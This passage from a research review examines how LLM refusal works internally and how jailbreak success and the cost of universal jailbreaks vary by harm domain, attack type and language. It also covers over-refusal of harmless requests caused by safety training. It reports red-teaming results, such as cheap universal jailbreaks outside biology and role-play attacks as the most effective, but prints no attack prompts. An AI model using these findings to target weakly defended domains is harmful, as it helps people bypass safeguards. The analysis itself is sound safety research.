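| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The last row helps reconcile these results with the 2024 study, which also used a mixture of harms. A direction calculated from varied refusals captures what they have in common, while one calculated from a single kind of refusal may miss much of it.

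By contrast, adding almost any of the 11 directions strongly enough made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. Refusal therefore resembles an alarm with several sensors, where any one can set it off but disconnecting one leaves the others working. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into simpler features and found a small core shared by many kinds of refusal, plus a long tail specific to one or a few. Much of the tail seemed to affect the style of the refusal, such as whether it included a legal disclaimer, rather than whether the model refused.

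This is weaker evidence for harm-specific refusal than the table alone suggests. The directions for harmful requests were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests. Each direction also came from only 32 refused and 32 harmless prompts, so some of the differences may be noise. Joad and colleagues also write that removing the general safety direction made refusals of safety-related requests collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures in the table.

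Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions directly rather than by averaging activations. They looked for directions that cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed, with little effect on harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions, meaning that every positive combination of a few basic directions also worked. They also found separate directions that had little effect on one another.

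None of these directions was tied to a particular harm, so the result doesn't show that a model refuses fraud and weapons requests in different ways. The extra directions also don't seem to act as backups. If removing any one of them can disable refusal, an attacker has more targets.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* (2026) summarises an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which found one direction in the model's activations for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and another for refusal at the formatting tokens after it. Changing the harmfulness direction had different effects from changing the refusal direction. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal even though the activations still represented the request as harmful.

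This may resolve an apparent conflict in earlier work. Arditi and colleagues note that their suffix greatly reduced activity along the refusal direction, whereas a previous study found that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be right if the studies measured different things.

The separation isn't complete, though. At least in Qwen 2.5 14B, damaging refusal also damaged the ability to recognise harm. When Orgad and colleagues removed the model's refusal weights, the share of harmful requests it labelled harmful fell from 99% to 63%. A more destructive method of removing refusal reduced the share to 18%. After that treatment, the model explained that a request for help with software piracy was harmful because the term "pirate software" was ambiguous.

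Models also differ in what triggers refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models. In OLMo and GPT-OSS, refusal depended on a fairly narrow representation of harm, although the evidence for GPT-OSS was only correlational. In a third model it depended on broader moral content, and the result for the fourth was unclear. A model whose refusals depend on the narrow representation might represent an unusual request as unfair or disloyal and still answer it, because that information doesn't affect refusal.

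Safety training can teach a model to refuse a request without removing the knowledge needed to answer it. Yang and colleagues translated the intermediate activations of three small Qwen 1.5 models into words. While the 4-billion-parameter model was refusing two requests, the recovered words included "credentials" and "phishing". After further training on 200 harmful examples, the model used these words in harmful answers to the same requests.

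### Predictions for an unusual request

These findings suggest four possible outcomes when a model receives an unusual harmful request. The last column shows what the model would probably answer if someone asked it separately whether the request was harmful.

| Inside the model | Plain request | Request with a broad attack | "Is this harmful?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recognises the harm, and refusal is shared across harms | Refuses | Usually answers | Yes |
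| It recognises the harm, but refusal is partly specific to each harm | Refuses | May still refuse | Yes |
| It recognises the harm, but this doesn't trigger refusal | Answers | Answers | Yes |
| It doesn't recognise the harm | Answers | Answers | No |

A model probably recognises some harmful requests more strongly than others. Suppose it refuses whenever its internal refusal signal is above 5, and an attack lowers the signal by 3. A familiar malware request with a signal of 9 would fall to 6, and the model would still refuse. An unusual request that the model only partly recognises might start at 6 and fall to 3, so the attack would work. The model would not refuse a request with a signal of 2, even without an attack.

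If refusal is shared across harms, attacks should work at least as well on poorly recognised harms as on familiar ones. If it is partly specific to each harm, the same attack might lower the signal for an unfamiliar harm only from 6 to 5.5, and the model would still refuse. The experiments on suffixes and weights suggest that the shared component is large, but they used harms that the models had probably learned to refuse.

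An attack's success rate alone cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 unusual requests when users ask plainly and 85 when they add an attack. The success rate is 85%, but the attack changed the outcome for only 45 requests, or three quarters of the 60 that the model refused when asked plainly (assuming the attack caused no new refusals). The safeguards failed on the other 40 without any attack. Asking the model whether each of those 40 requests is harmful would help show why it answered them, although the question might lead it to recognize a harm it had missed when answering.

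## Which kinds of harm do attacks reach most easily?

If a model refuses different kinds of harmful requests through mostly the same mechanism, an attack that disables refusal should work about equally well on all of them. But developers of commercial models add filters for particular topics, and these seem to make help with biological weapons much harder to obtain than help with most other harms. In models without such filters, attack success varies less between harms, and some of the variation may be noise or result from how researchers judged the answers.

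### Five hours or ten minutes

AISI's testers measure a safeguard's strength by how long an expert takes to find a universal attack against it. For one model, Davies reports that this took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Davies attributes the gap to companies focusing their safeguards on a narrow set of misuse requests, for example through separate classifiers and extra training.

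The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* makes a second comparison, for biological misuse only, between two models released six months apart. Testers broke the earlier model in ten minutes with a publicly known attack. Breaking the later one took a new attack and over seven hours, about 40 times the effort. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse improved much less. Together, the two comparisons suggest that a model with strong biological safeguards can be about as easy to break for other harms as an older model was for biology.

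The institute gives two reasons why attacks reach some categories of harm more easily than others. Some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, cover only one category of request. Harmful requests that resemble few legitimate ones are also easier to block without getting in the way of ordinary users. Differences in robustness between models do not come mainly from how capable the models are, at least in data from a public attack competition, where scores on a science test explained less than a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097).

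Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough" metric. It depends on the tester's skill and luck, and a ten-minute time may only mean that an old trick still works. The talk doesn't break down the "other" categories, so some of them may be much better defended than ten minutes implies. A long attack time also doesn't mean that every request in a category is protected. The UK AI Security Institute found that, even within a single misuse category, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

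### A search across five high-risk domains

Timm and colleagues searched systematically for attacks in their July 2026 study for FAR.AI. They assembled 67 attack components, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums: 23 basic strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 ways of transforming the text and 6 fixed follow-up messages. The researchers drew 1,000 attacks at random from more than 100 million possible combinations, and an experienced tester designed another 500 from components that tend to work.

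The study used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. To save money, it first tested each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that succeeded on at least half moved on to 24 requests and then, if they again succeeded on at least half, to all 72. An attack with a measured success rate of 75%, the study's threshold for a universal jailbreak, would pass the first screen about 97% of the time, so the screening probably missed few broad attacks. The study did not test attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

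None of the 1,500 attacks was universal in any domain against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks and 385 of the expert's 500 attacks were universal in at least one domain. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks and 231 of the expert's were. The expert's success rate was therefore about 12 times the random attacks' rate on Grok and 26 times on Gemini.

Biology was the exception, with no universal jailbreak found on either model. The table gives the estimated cost of finding one by random search for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and drops weak attacks early. For biology, it gives a statistical lower bound. The next two columns show how often the provider blocked plain requests before the model began to answer, and the last shows how many real successes the automatic judge missed in a human-labelled sample.

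| Domain | Cost, Grok 4.5 | Cost, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain requests blocked, Grok 4.5 | Plain requests blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Successes missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | 39% | 1% | 19% |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | 82% | 99% | 33% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | 6% | 0% | 23% |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | 0% | 0% | 11% |

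The order of the other four domains is much less certain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but in the table it is the most expensive of the four. The two figures probably come from different formulas. Timm and colleagues describe two methods. One is a simple average, which divides total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. The other, used for the table, estimates what an attacker would spend to find one reliable jailbreak and corrects for near-duplicates. They report that the choice of method doesn't change the ranking of the models, but it apparently does change the ranking of the domains.

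The announcement also overstates how broad the cheapest attacks are. It says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that extracted harmful information in every domain. In the full study, $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and no attack was universal in biology.

Most of the universal jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain. The expert's attacks were more likely to be universal in three or more domains, so combining strong components seems to make an attack broader as well as more reliable.

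The two searches found largely the same weaknesses. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of the two vulnerable models and five domains by average success rate, once for the random attacks and once for the expert's. The rank correlation was 0.93, about what would result if each combination moved one place between the rankings. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more efficiently instead of finding new ones. If so, a developer could locate weak domains with a random search alone. But ten combinations are few, and part of the agreement may reflect that Grok was weaker than Gemini overall. Both searches also used the same 67 components, so neither could reveal a weakness that only another technique can exploit.

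The study covers only high-risk domains. Maple and colleagues point out that this omits hazards such as non-violent crime, hate and self-harm, which general-purpose models encounter. Timm and colleagues argue that a model with weak safeguards in biology and cyber, where developers have worked hardest, is probably weak elsewhere too. That is reasonable, but strong safeguards in those two domains wouldn't show that a model is well protected elsewhere.

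### Ten requests per category

Studies that cover more kinds of harm often include very few requests for each. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, tested ten models with TEMPEST, an automated attack that adapts its messages during a conversation. TEMPEST builds a new conversation for every request, so it is not a universal attack, but the results can still show whether some harms are easier to reach than others.

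On six of the ten models, the attack succeeded on 96% to 100% of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, so success rates could barely differ between categories. The differences were larger on the more resistant models. MiniMax M2, a Chinese model, gave harmful answers to 10% of the requests about violence and 70% of those about privacy. Young suggests that such models may have had safety training for specific categories.

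Young grouped the 100 requests into five categories, with 60 under illegal activities and ten in each of the others. The figures for MiniMax M2 therefore mean one success out of ten and seven out of ten. A 95% confidence interval shows which underlying success rates are reasonably compatible with such a result. The Wilson interval works fairly well for small samples. If p is the observed success rate and n the number of requests, its limits are

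[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

One success out of ten is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 40%, and seven out of ten with about 40% to 89%. The true rates could therefore be nearly equal or more than 80 points apart.

The intervals barely overlap, and the difference looks more convincing in a direct comparison. If both categories were equally easy to attack, a split at least as uneven as one against seven would happen only about 2% of the time. But this pair is the paper's chosen example of a difference between categories. The five categories form ten pairs, which makes 40 comparisons across the four resistant models. Even if no categories differed, chance could produce up to 0.8 splits this uneven on average, so finding one would not be surprising.

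The main judge's labels add more uncertainty, because a second automatic judge disagreed with about 21% of them in a sample of 500 conversations, or roughly two in ten. Changing two labels in each category could turn one against seven into three against five. Young also didn't test plain requests, so MiniMax M2 might have answered some of the privacy requests without any attack.

Larger categories help, but slowly. The table shows the interval when an attack succeeds on half the requests in a category.

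| Requests in the category | 95% interval around a 50% success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 24 | 31% to 69% |
| 72 | 39% to 61% |
| 381 | 45% to 55% |

These intervals account only for random variation in the choice of test requests. The real uncertainty is greater if the requests are near-duplicates or the judge makes consistent mistakes.

### Eleven hazards in open-weight models

Maple and colleagues tested a wider range of harms in the October 2026 MLCommons benchmark, which has 24 prompts for each of 11 hazards. The eight models all have downloadable weights, and the results cover eleven known jailbreaks as well as the plain prompts. The benchmark's main measure is the Resilience Gap:

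Resilience Gap = (share of safe answers to plain prompts) − (share of safe answers under attack).

The overall share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the other five averaged roughly zero. The three models that gave fewer unsafe answers under attack were all among those five.

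| Hazard | Resilience Gap (points) | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
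| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

Attacks produced unsafe answers most often about intellectual property, but they raised the rate of unsafe answers most for violent crimes. They also narrowed the gap between the hazards with the highest and lowest rates from 19 percentage points to 8.

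Maple and colleagues suggest that the attacks disguise requests so that models no longer recognise them, which would reduce refusals most for the hazards that models refuse most reliably when asked plainly. They also note that rates that start high have less room to rise, but this explains little here because even the rate for sexual content could have risen by 80 points.

Some models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, which is one possible reason for the three negative gaps. Such refusals could also have made the hazards more alike, because they would reduce unsafe answers most for the hazards that began with many of them. MLCommons withholds each model's results by hazard, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

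The type of attack mattered more than the hazard. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct overrides and small changes to the text succeeded 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. Success rates therefore differed by more than 20 points between attack types, compared with 8 points between the best-protected and worst-protected hazards.

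Some of the differences between hazards may also be due to chance. With 24 prompts and eight models, each plain rate comes from 192 answers. For violent crimes, three of those answers were unsafe, which gives an interval of about 0.5% to 4.5%, so the rise to 16.67% under attack is very unlikely to be chance. For sexual content, the interval of 15% to 27% includes the rate under attack, so the apparent improvement may be noise. The true intervals are probably wider, because all eight models answered the same 24 prompts.

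Those prompts also leave out requests that nearly every model refuses, so the rates don't measure coverage of a hazard as a whole. The researchers began with about 12,000 prompts and kept only those that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely. For each hazard, they then took the 75 prompts with the most safe answers, and two reviewers chose 24 that were clear and easy to transform.

The judge's errors make the absolute figures even harder to interpret. On 859 answers labelled by people, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second rate must be lower on the benchmark as a whole, because otherwise the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of answers even if all were safe, and it flagged 18.65%. The labelled answers presumably included more difficult cases. Correcting the results for each hazard would require knowing how the judge's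 error rates vary between hazards.

### Why biology is harder to reach

The best way to test whether targeted investment protects biology is to keep the model fixed and change its safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) comes close to this. When SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested an early version of the OpenAI model with its biology filters turned off, the model rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading screening. Every version with full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the benchmark. The test covered only one task and involved no deliberate attack, but it shows how much a topic's protection can depend on a dedicated filter and how a developer can strengthen the model itself once someone points out a gap.

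FAR.AI's results fit this explanation. Biology was the only domain in which both Grok and Gemini blocked most plain requests, and the only one in which neither had a universal jailbreak. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology on the earlier Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5, even though the other four domains had at least as many universal jailbreaks as before. This would make sense if Grok's developer had worked specifically on biology, but Timm and colleagues don't say what changed.

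Blocking plain requests is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for withstanding attacks. Grok blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, yet a universal jailbreak for chemistry cost only about $102. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked only about 1% of plain chemical requests before generation but withstood every attack, so its safety training or later filters must have stopped the attacks.

Models with downloadable weights show much less sign of a special defence for biology. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain they tested, including biology, cyberattacks and terrorism. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests and up to 99.4% under a single reusable attack, which worked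 in every domain. Success rates this high could hide differences in how hard each domain is to break, but the MLCommons results show a similar pattern at rates far below 100%. Models gave unsafe answers to plain requests about indiscriminate weapons less often than for most other hazards, but under attack the rate was close to the average for all hazards.

There are several other possible explanations for differences between categories, and they matter to different degrees.

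Gaps in the models' knowledge are unlikely to explain the results for biology, although an attack can also fail because the model doesn't know enough to give a useful answer. The UK AI Security Institute found that leading models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended biology questions, and that jailbroken answers are nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. Grok 4.5 presumably knows at least as much biology as Grok 4.3.

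Knowledge may matter more in the MLCommons results. For hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content, the text itself is the harm, and writing it usually takes little expertise. Models gave unsafe answers to plain requests in these five categories 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 6.8% in the other six. Under attack, the rates were closer, at 20.5% and 17.1%. An attack can't supply missing knowledge, so most of the original difference was probably due to how readily the models refused.

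An attack's success count includes requests that the model would have answered anyway. When Timm and colleagues sent Grok 4.5 each request ten times without an attack, it answered seven of the 72 radiological and nuclear requests at least once, four about explosives, three about cyberattacks, one about biology and none about chemistry. These numbers are small compared with the 54 successes an attack needs in a domain. They also don't match the order of the table's cost estimates, in which chemistry was the cheapest domain to break.

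FAR.AI's judge missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in the labelled sample. If that rate held throughout the study, an attack that worked on every biology request would have scored about 67% and usually fallen short of the 75% threshold. This alone could explain why the study found no universal jailbreaks for biology. But the judge also missed 27% of the successes in explosives, which would limit a perfect attack to about 73%, and the study still found universal jailbreaks there on both models. The misses must therefore be concentrated in certain kinds of answers. The judge's errors may have caused the study to miss some broad attacks on biology, but they probably don't explain the whole difference.

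Developers' policies allow some of the content that a benchmark counts as unsafe. MLCommons applies one standard to every model, so a high rate of unsafe responses for sexual content may partly reflect a developer's choice to permit it. Policies also differ within a single subject. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology prompts in three tiers: the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict; risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss; and related biology that should be open to everyone. A model's biology score depends heavily on how many prompts come from each tier.

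How often a model refuses can also change after its release. SecureBio found that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless prompts to about 57% in early November 2026. If one category of harm were tested in October and another in November, a difference in results could therefore reflect a change of policy rather than a difference between the harms.

The newest figures suggest that biology isn't always better protected than chemistry. In Gray Swan's November 2026 tests, attacks broke GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in 1.4% of attempts for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. GPT-6.2 Sol's rates were 2.3% and 3.3%, and Gemini 4 Neon also did slightly worse on biology. These results show that developers can protect another subject about as well as biology. Such small differences don't show that biology is now the weaker domain, because the two benchmarks use different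 requests, which may not be equally difficult. A harm that no developer has singled out would have neither a dedicated filter nor extra training, and breaking the safeguards against it would probably take closer to ten minutes than five hours.

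## Does safety training carry over to harms it did not include?

Safety training carries over to categories of harm it left out, but it protects against them less well than training that covers them. A model can also fail to refuse a familiar kind of harmful request when it appears in an unfamiliar form. Broadening the training often makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

### What the examples could teach

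If x is a harmful request and y an example refusal, training on such pairs adjusts the model to reduce

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the refusal. Nothing in this formula tells the model why it should refuse. Suppose the data contains many requests about poisoning people and none about tampering with a neighbour's hearing aid. The model might learn not to help injure people, which would cover the hearing aid, or it might learn to refuse requests that mention poison. Both lessons fit the examples equally well.

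*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found example refusals particularly effective at keeping models safe during later fine-tuning. It suggests that refusals clearly signal harmful intent and so help the model recognise it, but leaves the mechanism to future work. Lists of harms can have surprising gaps. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) sorted its safety examples into seven categories meant to cover common malicious requests, but none of them is fraud, drugs or malware.

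Preference training compares a better answer y⁺ with a worse one y⁻. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), reduces

L = −log σ(β [log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x)]),

where p₀ is the model before this stage, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from p₀. The model learns where the boundary lies between two answers to the same request. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, took both answers to each harmful prompt from the model itself, so a prompt was useful only if the model sometimes refused it and sometimes complied. Of the 58,272 pairs they collected for one model, 53,184 came from harmless prompts. This stage therefore mostly taught the model what not to refuse.

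In adversarial training, developers add jailbreaks paired with safe answers to the training data. This exposes the model to more forms of request, but to new harmful intents only if the attackers choose some.

Training from a written policy looks more promising for unlisted harms, because a principle can apply to cases that nobody wrote down. In *EASE* (2025), a model that generates training data analyses each request, cites the relevant parts of a safety policy, and refuses, gives a safe partial answer or complies. A student model trained on this reasoning might work out that tampering with a hearing aid injures someone. But the policy has a section for each of eight harm categories, and a model that has learned to look for the matching section may not find one for an unusual harm.

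### Familiar harms in unfamiliar forms

In an influential 2023 paper, Wei and colleagues attributed such failures to what they called mismatched generalisation. A model learns far more languages, formats and styles in pre-training than its safety training covers, so it can understand a request in a form where it has never seen a refusal. On this account, a more capable model could be more exposed because it understands more forms.

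The following year, Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that putting a harmful request in the past tense could get past refusals. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) made the same change to their own requests and tested them on seven models. The effect varied widely between models. The share of answers with the maximum harm score rose from 18% to 39% on Mistral 7B and from 19% to 42% on Llama 3 8B, but only from 0% to 5% on GPT-4o mini, and it didn't rise on Qwen 2.5 7B.

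A natural remedy is to train on more forms of harmful requests. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) did this with WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts with answers. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests in 13 risk categories and the same number of harmless requests that resemble them. The researchers then disguised requests of both kinds using tactics from real users' conversations with chatbots, which gave 82,728 more harmful prompts and 78,706 more harmless ones.

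They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus different parts of this dataset. The first three results columns show attack success, and the last shows how often the model refused disguised harmless prompts. The hand-written jailbreaks came from a separate collection.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | WildJailbreak's disguised requests | Hand-written jailbreaks | Harmless prompts refused |
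|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only, plain and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

The disguised prompts were versions of the plain ones, so both sets covered the same harms. After training on plain requests, the model still answered most of the disguised ones. More surprisingly, the model trained only on disguised requests answered about a fifth of the plain ones, apparently because it had learned to react partly to the disguise.

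The harmless examples also seem to have improved generalisation. The model trained only on harmful prompts did best on WildJailbreak's own test, where it could succeed by refusing anything disguised in that style, but hand-written jailbreaks worked on it more than twice as often as on the model trained on all four kinds. Training the second model to answer some disguised prompts may have made its refusals depend more on the content. The full mixture probably also contained more examples, which may account for part of the difference.

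Wu and colleagues tested transfer between types of disguise more directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on past-tense requests alone, which cut the success rate of past-tense attacks from 41% to 12% and that of a collection of user-written jailbreaks from 49% to 30%. The training did not protect against attacks that used an invented persona, whose success rate went from 44% to 49%.

Training on a mixture of six disguises reduced the same three figures to 3%, 20% and 9%. The mixture included personas, so the 9% is not evidence about an unseen disguise. The mixture also contained only disguises that had worked against Llama 3.1 8B, so its examples may have been more instructive than the past-tense ones.

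Languages give the cleanest test of whether safety training carries over to forms of request it did not include. Neuwinger and colleagues took harmful English prompts, replaced the words that made them harmful with labelled slots, translated the resulting templates and refilled the slots. This avoids asking a safety-trained model to translate a complete harmful request, which it would often refuse. They trained models on prompts in 44 languages and tested them on HarmBench requests in 60, including 16 that were not in the safety data. The table shows attack success before and after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, excluding English.

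| Model | Trained languages | Held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

Attack success fell by about 88% in the languages used in training and by 78% to 87% in the held-out languages. Some held-out languages have close relatives in the training data, such as Bosnian, which is close to Croatian and Serbian. Basque and Georgian have none, yet on Apertus attack success fell from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque and 1.3% in Georgian.

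Some languages had worse results than the averages. On Apertus, attack success fell only from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu. Without those two languages, the average for held-out languages after training would be about 1.4%, almost the same as for the trained languages. On Olmo, attack success in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was in the training data.

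Some newer models still answer harmful requests at different rates depending on the language, but the pattern is not consistent. Without this extra training, Olmo 3.1 32B answered none of HarmBench's 200 original English requests but 13.7% of the translated versions. Qwen3.5 27B answered about 0.5% of each, and Llama 3.3 70B answered a larger share in English than in translation.

Even for Qwen, whose overall rate was low, at least one translated version worked for 42% of the HarmBench requests it had refused in the original. Each request had roughly 870 translated versions. If each version had an independent 0.4% chance of success, at least one would have worked for about 97% of requests, so the failures must be concentrated in certain requests.

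Requests that involve tools or images create further mismatches. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all from 2025, on harmful requests that involved calling a tool. The models made the call for 21.3% to 44.1% of the requests, and 36.5% to 77.9% of the answers that followed were harmful. Each model therefore gave harmful answers to somewhere between 8% and 34% of all the harmful requests.

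*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined requests to locate something in a picture for a harmful purpose. Before extra training, one model refused about 10% of these requests and another refused almost none. Afterwards, both refused at least about 86% in every category, and refusal rates were lowest for harm to robots and property. Developers can evidently close such a gap once they know about the format.

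### Harms left out of training

Some unusual requests involve a familiar kind of harm with unfamiliar details, such as a local extremist group that English-language datasets never mention. Neuwinger and colleagues tested requests with generic and local names, keeping the rest of the wording the same. On two models, attacks succeeded about as often with local names as with generic ones, but fewer than half of the requests that worked with at least one kind of name worked with both. Of those that worked with only one kind, about 45% worked only with local names.

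After safety training, requests with local names succeeded on Apertus 0.1% of the time in the held-out languages, down from 13.7%. The safety data contained no examples in those languages, so the model had not simply memorised a list of names. However, the requests involved familiar kinds of harm.

The best direct evidence on wholly omitted categories is an experiment by Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They started with a version of Mistral 7B that had learned to follow instructions but had received no safety training. It gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples came from many categories for the "broad" copies, but all concerned either harassment or illegal acts for the "narrow" copies.

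Harm categories overlap, so to hold out weapons and misinformation, the researchers removed every harassment example that also involved weapons and every illegal-acts example that also involved misinformation. Every narrow model was much safer than the starting model, both on HarmBench as a whole and on its held-out category, and the broad models were safer than the narrow ones. Even the worst narrow model's rate of harmful answers was about 56 percentage points lower than the starting model's.

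These figures put rough limits on the transfer. The starting model's unsafe rate was between 90% and 100%, so the worst narrow model still gave harmful answers to at least a third of requests. But the broad models could not have improved by more than 100 points, so narrow training achieved at least 56% of the improvement from broad training.

The result probably overstates how well safety training carries over to rare harms. People online often condemn weapons offences and misinformation, and Mistral would have learned this before any safety training. A few hundred refusals may have been enough to make it apply what it had learned. A harm that its pre-training data rarely discusses, or never describes as harmful, would be a much harder test. The experiment also used plain requests, so it doesn't show whether the model would still refuse a held-out harm when the request uses a jailbreak.

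Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in *TRIDENT*, which divides harmful intents into 14 domains. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on two domains and another on all 14. Both versions improved on all 14 domains, but the version trained on two did slightly better on those two and worse on the other 12 than the version trained on all 14.

The experiment used only requests of 20 to 50 tokens to control for wording, but that controls length rather than vocabulary. Requests from 14 domains will use more varied words than requests from two. The test requests also came from the same generated dataset, which probably gave the broader version an advantage. The results support covering more domains, but they don't cleanly separate the effect of new intents from that of new words.

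*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) found that models have some internal harm signals that are shared across categories of harm and others that are specific to particular categories. This is consistent with safety training carrying over partially to harms it did not include.

Transfer seems weaker when nothing in the request sounds harmful. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) tested six models on child safety, including requests for entertainment recommendations. Models that handled recognised harms well did not consistently handle innocent-looking requests well. Adding a word such as "vulgar" made most models' answers safer, although the child needed the same protection without it. The added word can change what a good answer looks like, so the comparison doesn't measure only whether models recognise the harm. But the result suggests that some models rely on warning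 words, which many unusual harmful requests won't contain.

The multilingual study's category results provide little evidence about transfer, because they cover existing models before the new safety training and the order of the categories depends on the test set. Translated attacks on Olmo 3.1 32B worked for 10.8% of HarmBench requests about crime and 16.8% of those about "harm and misuse". On the other test set, drawn from the WildGuardMix collection, the rates were 19.1% and 8.7%. Evidently, a category's name is not enough to predict how well a model will handle the requests in it.

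### The cost in harmless requests

In the WildJailbreak experiment, training only on harmful prompts raised refusals of disguised harmless prompts from 0.8% to 54.4%. Refusals of plain harmless prompts that sounded dangerous rose only from 8.4% to 10.0%. Over-refusal therefore also depends on how a request is phrased, and a test that used only plain requests would have missed nearly all of the increase.

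Neuwinger and colleagues filled the same templates with harmless words to create matched harmless requests. The table shows averages across languages, along with scores on a test of school mathematics.

| Model and stage | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, original | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3 |
| After example refusals and answers | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3 |
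| After DPO as well | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, original | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0 |
| After example refusals and answers | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6 |
| After DPO as well | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0 |
| After example refusals and answers | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9 |
| After DPO as well | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5 |

The first stage accounted for most of the drop in attack success, and DPO then removed much of the over-refusal. Olmo was the worst affected, refusing about seven times as many harmless requests after both stages as before. All three models also got worse at mathematics, which the researchers attribute mainly to aggressive fine-tuning.

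Llama's final over-refusal rate looks almost unchanged, but its refusals on OR-Bench, a separate set of English requests that sound harmful, rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Apertus's refusals on OR-Bench fell from 82.6% to 34.6%. Someone who tested only one of these models on one of these sets could conclude that the training barely changed over-refusal, greatly increased it or greatly reduced it.

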